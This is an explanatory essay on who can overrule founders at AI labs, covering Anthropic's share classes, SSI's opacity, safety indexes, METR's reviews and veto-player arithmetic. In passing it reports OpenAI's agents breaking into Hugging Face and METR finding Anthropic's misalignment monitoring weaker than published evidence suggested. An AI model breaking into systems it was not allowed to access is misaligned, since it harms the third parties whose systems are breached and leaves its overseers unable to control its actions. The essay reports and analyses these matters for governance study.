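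Leaks come out faster than court records and can be accurate. In late September 2026, Reuters described Anthropic's share structure from an unpublished copy of its prospectus (republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026). The version Anthropic filed four weeks later gave the founders the same share of the votes. But Reuters had seen a nearly finished legal document. The reports about Thinking Machines are weaker evidence because they relied on documents that predate the final deal.

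### Documents that normally stay private

| Document | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Voting agreement | Who chooses each director, and which shareholders have promised to vote with the founder |
| Shareholder list | How many votes each founder and investor holds |
| Investors' rights agreement and side letters | What investors get to see, and which decisions need their approval |
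| Board and committee minutes | Whether the directors discussed a danger, and who objected |
| Compute contracts | Whether a supplier could suspend a training run, and with how much notice |

AI laws make few of these documents public. People can't use public-records requests to get the confidential risk summaries that large developers send to California under SB 53. New York will collect a list of major owners from 2027, which the state could use to identify a founder's main backers, but the list won't show how many votes each one has.

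### What Safe Superintelligence publishes

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had raised $7 billion by August 2026 and has published almost nothing about how it makes decisions. At the end of 2025, the updates page on its website held two notices. The first, from September 2024, announced $1 billion of funding and named five investors. In the second, SSI (2025) reported that co-founder Daniel Gross had left, Sutskever was now chief executive and Daniel Levy was president. Sutskever added that "the technical team continues to report to me".

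Neither notice names the directors or explains the voting rights, so outsiders can't tell whether Sutskever could win every vote. The notices also don't mention a safety policy, which SB 53 doesn't require SSI to publish. Outsiders do know that Sutskever runs both the company and its research, so a researcher who objected to a training run would probably have to persuade him first.

At its launch, SSI wrote that its team, investors and business model were "all aligned to achieve SSI", and that there would be no distraction by "management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). This statement describes the founders' intentions, but not what the investors could do if they changed their minds or what anyone could do if Sutskever did.

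The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart) wrote in August 2026 that SSI had published no research and that its website had long offered little more than a mission statement and a link for job applicants. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) gathers clues that SSI's first model was coming soon, and the main ones came from SSI's investors. Gavin Baker of Atreides Management said on a podcast that SSI planned to release a model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, then wrote that he had access to an important new model that he didn't name. Many people guessed it was SSI's.

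Globes reported that AI experts believed SSI's model could update its own weights while it reads. SSI had not confirmed this. If it is true, tests done before release would be a weaker guide to the model's later behavior, and outsiders would have more reason to ask who at SSI can switch it off.

### What Anthropic's listing brought out

Anthropic disclosed far more when it went public. Before it filed its prospectus, analysts at PitchBook listed founder control and the future status of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust among the "binary unknowns" about the company. When Anthropic announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft, it gave no share price or number of shares. The public version came out on October 26, 2026, and the shares began trading 24 days later.

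The prospectus creates five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes how they work. Four of them are:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | None |
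| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the company the founders own. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, and each co-founder has about 240 million Class A shares:

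846.8 million ÷ 0.05 ≈ 16.9 billion shares in total

7 × 240 million ÷ 16.9 billion ≈ 10%

The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would leave them with about 2% of the company, but they would still have 50.1% of the general vote.

A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast that vote, so no founder controls it alone, whereas Musk can win a shareholder vote at SpaceX by himself. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. A founder can lose their place in the group by quitting, selling too many shares or being dismissed for cause. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

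In the filing, the company justifies the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns that the structure may lead to decisions that hurt its finances and the value of its Class A shares. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so companies have a good reason to be this blunt. That makes a prospectus better evidence than a blog post about a lab's values.

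The trust elects four of the seven directors. The other three are the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, who chairs the board; and one whom Anthropic had not yet named in September. If those three vote to release a model, the trust's directors can block it only if all four object. In October, the trust had one empty seat and four trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

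All of this assumes that the board gets to vote on the release. Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, saw no explicit rule in the prospectus that guarantees such a vote. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders had helped select the first ones. Securities law requires a company to explain who elects its directors, because investors need to know how much power their votes carry, but it has no specific rule about naming the person who approves a new model.

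OpenAI is still private, but the public can read its memorandum with California's attorney general. Even so, Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because so little has to be public.

### Grades from published documents

Several groups try to rate companies using the public evidence. The best known of these ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. Four didn't answer, including xAI for the first time.

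| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 0.0 | Yes, except on whistleblowing |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.5 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.0 | No |
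| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.0 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.5 | No |

SSI and Thinking Machines aren't in the index, which mainly covers companies that have released the most capable models. A lab can therefore avoid being graded by keeping its model private.

Readers also learn little about founder control from the governance grade. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, and only one concerns the company's structure. Meta's whole entry under that indicator is "For-profit company", although Mark Zuckerberg can win any shareholder vote. The entry for xAI covers the loss of its benefit corporation status and its sale to SpaceX, but not Musk's voting power.

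The whistleblowing scores depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute gave a zero on any point where it found no information, so a lab with a good but secret policy scores the same as a lab with none. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, but it described its rules in the survey and scored slightly higher than OpenAI, which publishes its policy. The institute acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

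The reviewers' written comments are more useful than the grades for learning who could stop a model. They found that xAI's safety framework doesn't define who makes decisions or create an oversight body, which makes its danger thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Each company might have better private rules, but outsiders have no reason to assume so.

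Grades also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Companies can rewrite the documents a grade is based on. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

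Other ratings have similar limits. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so neither rating independently confirms the other. The tracker AI Lab Watch was last updated in September 2025. Stanford's 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave xAI 14 points out of 100, one of its two lowest scores. The index measures how much companies disclose about their models, so a lab could score well even if its founder makes every decision.

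### What METR saw and the public didn't

An outside assessor can learn much more if the lab gives it access. In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

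METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the published report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR, people who had read only the report could not have known that they were too optimistic about the monitoring.

METR used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers.

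Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a rival could copy a method that doubles the pace of research. But outsiders can't check whether each deletion was necessary. They have to trust METR, which depends on Anthropic for access. Anthropic did allow METR to publish sharp criticism, so the reviews are still better evidence than a survey answer.

On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A private lab would have no prospectus in which to disclose such a conclusion. Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected from future models, and the public record doesn't show whether METR's review influenced the decision.

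### Questions to put to a lab

Outsiders still need evidence when a respected safety researcher sits on a lab's board. When Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee, he wrote that this was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) asks the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

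A lab could answer most of the questions below without revealing anything about how it builds its models. If it refuses, outsiders can still check the charter.

| Question | Document that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Can one person win any vote of the board? | The charter |
| Can the founder win any shareholder vote, and does that take the other founders' support? | The charter, shareholder list and voting agreement |
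| Who can dismiss the founder as chief executive? | The charter, bylaws and voting agreement |
| Who has to approve a large training run, internal use and a release, and who can overrule them? | The safety framework and the board's written delegation of authority |
| When did someone last delay or stop a model, and why? | Board or safety committee minutes |
| Could an investor or compute supplier stop a run? | The investors' rights agreement and compute contracts |
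| What did outside assessors see, and what did the lab remove from their reports? | The assessors' contracts and a list of redactions |
| May current and former staff warn a regulator about a danger? | The whistleblowing policy, employment contracts and severance agreements |

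## Would more people with the power to say no make a lab safer?

Asking who can overrule a founder assumes that a lab is safer when somebody can. Some founders and their defenders believe it is less safe, because they expect investors to do the overruling and to want a faster release.

### The case for a founder who answers to nobody

Ilya Sutskever and his co-founders made a similar argument when they launched Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. Computing's *Ilya Sutskever forms new AI startup to pursue 'safe superintelligence'* quotes their statement that under SSI's business model "safety, security, and progress are all insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would also avoid "a competitive rat race", according to GZERO Media. Anthropic defends its founders' voting majority on similar grounds in its prospectus.

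The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have a theory of how companies without protection from takeovers lose their principles, a process they call "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the theory to AI labs. Suppose a listed lab's shares trade at $100, and a bidder offers $110 because it plans to save money by cutting safety tests. A small shareholder gains $10 a share by selling and has almost no influence on whether the bid succeeds, so even one who cares about safety may sell. Directors who want to keep control may cut the tests themselves before a bidder appears. A founder with supervoting shares can refuse the bid.

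Critics of supervoting shares often cite Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who warned in 1932 about the separation of ownership from control. Sonnenfeld and Tian reply that Berle and Means feared companies with millions of powerless small shareholders, where a hired executive with no stock could do as they pleased. A controlling founder prevents that. This is a reason to prefer a founder to an unaccountable manager, but it doesn't show that a founder is safer without a safety committee than with one.

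SSI's record somewhat supports the founders' case. Dina reported that two years after its launch, the lab was worth $32 billion and still had nothing to sell. A board full of investors might not have waited that long for something to sell.

### Pressure that votes don't stop

A founder who can't be outvoted may still need money. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutskever that OpenAI was spending an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever answered that competitors use much of their computing to serve customers, so the gap in research computing was smaller than it looked. Eight months later, SSI took Nvidia's investment to scale up.

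The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that AI labs have protected themselves against the wrong people. It calls employees and suppliers with a stake in a lab's future profits "superstakeholders". They can push a lab towards profit by leaving or withholding chips, as OpenAI's staff and Microsoft showed in 2023. Supervoting shares don't protect against either threat. Mira Murati's reported control of her board didn't prevent the departures that put Thinking Machines Lab's funding round in doubt.

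Some of the hurry also comes from founders themselves. SSI's launch statement promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

Founder control also makes a lab's policy depend on one person's judgement, which can change. In 2024 Sutskever said SSI would release nothing before a safe superintelligence. When Patel asked the following year whether that was still the plan, Sutskever replied "Maybe". He had come to think that people need to see powerful AI to understand it, and that developers should release it gradually. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer largely because people used them and engineers fixed the failures. These are respectable arguments, and neither is about revenue. But whether Sutskever controls SSI's votes isn't public, and if he does, nobody else could have held him to the first plan or forced him to drop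 it if it was wrong.

A founder can choose to listen, and Fortune (2025) noted that Murati might be able to abstain from using her votes. But founders are least likely to abstain when they feel certain, including when they are wrong and the lab needs to stop them.

One-person control probably also makes labs differ more from each other, because a single founder can be more cautious or more reckless than any committee would be. Caution at one lab doesn't offset recklessness at another, since a reckless lab can release a dangerous model alone and a cautious lab can't make other labs pause.

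### What studies of supervoting shares measured

Economists have mostly studied founder control through share values. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick looked at American companies with two classes of shares between 1995 and 2002. They found that these companies were worth more, relative to their assets, when insiders owned more of the business, and less when insiders held more of the votes. A second method, meant to separate cause from effect, gave similar but less certain results.

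Critics call the gap between a controller's votes and ownership a "wedge". They argue that a founder who sells down from 51% of a company to 25% but keeps control has less reason to avoid waste. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found that as the wedge widened, chief executives earned more and companies more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that young companies with two share classes were more valuable than similar companies with one, but that the advantage faded over the following years.

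These results matter to investors, but they are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Share prices leave out harm to people who own no shares, and nothing in the samples resembles an AI catastrophe. A founder who held back a profitable but dangerous product would lower the company's value, so good judgement about safety would appear in this research as a disadvantage of founder control.

Safety grades don't settle the question either. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, each dominated by one person, scored well below Google DeepMind in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. But Google's founders also control the votes at its parent company, Alphabet.

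### Does the run continue by default?

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a theory of vetoes to compare governments, and it also applies to labs. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their views, the fewer changes they will all accept.

Suppose a lab tests each model for four weeks before release and can change that period only if every member of a committee agrees. Each member will accept any period that is closer to their own ideal than four weeks is.

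| Committee member | Ideal testing period | Changes they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | 8 weeks | Between 4 and 12 weeks |
| Chief scientist | 6 weeks | Between 4 and 8 weeks |
| Head of sales | 3 weeks | Between 2 and 4 weeks |

The head of safety and the chief scientist could agree on any testing period between four and eight weeks. If the head of sales also gets a veto, no change is possible and testing stays at four weeks, so in this case the extra veto makes the lab less safe.

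The power to make proposals matters too. If only the founder can make them and wants five weeks, the head of safety has to accept five or stay at four. Adding a veto player whose views lie between those of existing ones doesn't rule out any more changes. Tsebelis (2000) calls this the "absorption rule" in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. A fourth committee member who wanted seven weeks would therefore make no difference. By the same logic, three venture funds that all want an early release amount to one veto.

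Tsebelis doesn't claim that stability is good or bad, since that depends on the status quo, which he notes is more exactly called the "default outcome." At a lab, the effect of adding vetoes can depend on this default. If a training run continues until everyone agrees to stop it, each new veto makes it harder to stop. A contract that bars the board from halting a run without the founder's consent has this effect. If the run instead pauses at set points until everyone agrees to continue, each new veto makes it harder to continue. A safety committee that has to approve a release is therefore stronger than one that may object, because the release also waits when the committee is absent or uninformed.

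### The unilateralist's curse

Outside the lab, other developers may be able to do the same dangerous thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why well-meaning people in this position act too often. Suppose five labs have discovered the same technique, and each will publish it if publication seems likely to do more good than harm. Each lab's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each lab has about a 16% chance of wrongly expecting a benefit. The chance that at least one publishes is:

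1 − 0.841⁵ ≈ 58%

The most optimistic lab decides for all five, even though none of them is selfish.

A veto creates the opposite problem. If an idea's true value is +1 and all five labs have to agree to it, there is the same 58% chance that at least one wrongly blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution.

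They suggest a majority vote as one remedy. It follows the middle estimate instead of the most extreme one, and it reduces shared bias if people's biases are at least partly independent. They also show that letting one arbitrary person decide, such as the tallest, would remove the group's tilt towards acting or blocking. This is weak support for founder control, though a founder could quote it, because height has nothing to do with optimism about AI, whereas people who start AI labs are probably more confident than most that they can build it safely. A single decider, whether the founder or the tallest person, would also have nobody to correct their mistakes.

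Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their argument, since much progress came from people who defied their peers. Most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, for example, would presumably have opposed Daniel Ellsberg's decision to leak them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on this concession. The objection is somewhat persuasive at a lab, because a researcher who warns a regulator against colleagues' advice is also acting alone. It is less persuasive when someone wants to release a dangerous model, because people can publish a good idea later if they wrongly hold it back, but they can't recall a model's weights after release.

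### Five people who can refuse

Suppose a lab's dangerous decisions each face five people with a veto. Each catches 30% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones, and they judge independently. A dangerous decision gets through only if all five miss it, and a safe one only if none of them objects:

Dangerous decisions stopped: 1 − 0.70⁵ ≈ 83%

Safe decisions blocked: 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

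| People with a veto | Dangerous decisions stopped | Safe decisions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 10% |
| 3 | 66% | 14% |
| 4 | 76% | 19% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |

The first person adds 30 percentage points of protection at a cost of five. The fifth adds seven at a cost of four.

The value of five vetoes depends on how common and how harmful dangerous decisions are. If one decision in 100 is dangerous, the group blocks about 27 safe decisions for every dangerous one it stops. That isn't worth it if the danger is an embarrassing chatbot. But if the danger is a $1 trillion catastrophe and each wrongly blocked release costs $1 billion, the vetoes are easily worth it, because the blocked releases cost only about $27 billion for each catastrophe prevented.

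If the lab required two objections instead of one, the group would stop about 47% of dangerous decisions and block 2% of safe ones, doing better than a single reviewer on both counts. Requiring three objections, a majority, would stop 16% of the dangerous ones, because most of the group will rarely notice a danger that each person usually misses. Majority voting works better in the model of Bostrom and colleagues, where each person is right more often than not.

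A founder might also resubmit the same dangerous model after a veto. If the five people judge afresh each time, the model has about a 42% chance of getting through within three attempts. A veto therefore needs a rule that the lab can't resubmit a model without changing it or producing new evidence.

### When everyone relies on the founder's account

The figure of 83% assumes that the five people make unrelated mistakes. They won't if they all learn about the risk from the founder.

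Suppose the founder's account hides the danger in half of the dangerous cases, and nobody objects in those. In the other half, each person catches 60%. Each still catches 30% overall, but together they stop far fewer:

0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) ≈ 49%

However many people join on these terms, they can't stop more than half of the dangerous decisions. The founder has no reason to exaggerate the danger, so the group may still block 23% of safe decisions. The lab would get all the wrongly blocked decisions that come with five vetoes, but little more than half of the benefit.

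A sixth person who relies on the same account would raise the share of dangerous decisions stopped by less than half a percentage point. A sixth who sees the test results directly, and catches 30% of dangerous decisions whatever the founder reports, would raise it to about 65%. In its complaint against Travis Kalanick, Benchmark described relying on a founder's account, saying it gave up a veto at Uber because he had withheld an investigator's findings. Amazon's researchers saw test results directly because they tested Anthropic's Fable 5 themselves, though only after its release.

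### Would a rival take the lead?

If one lab stops, a competitor may build the same model a few months later and take less care with it. A founder who thinks their own lab is the most careful will therefore see a veto as dangerous.

Several founders believe this about their own labs, and they can't all be right. The size of the problem also depends on how many competitors are close behind. In the five-lab example, stopping one lab only reduces the chance that somebody publishes from 58% to 50%. With two capable labs, stopping one reduces it from 29% to 16%. A month's delay loses the lead only if a competitor is less than a month behind.

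Competitors can sometimes stop together. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. Those scientists had much less money at stake than AI labs do. But Sutskever told Patel he expected fierce competitors to collaborate more on safety as AI became visibly more powerful.

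A joint pause would also depend on who could end it. If a founder has full control of a lab, they can join or leave a pause in an afternoon, so competitors have little reason to trust the lab's promise to pause. They could trust it more if the lab needed other people's consent to restart.
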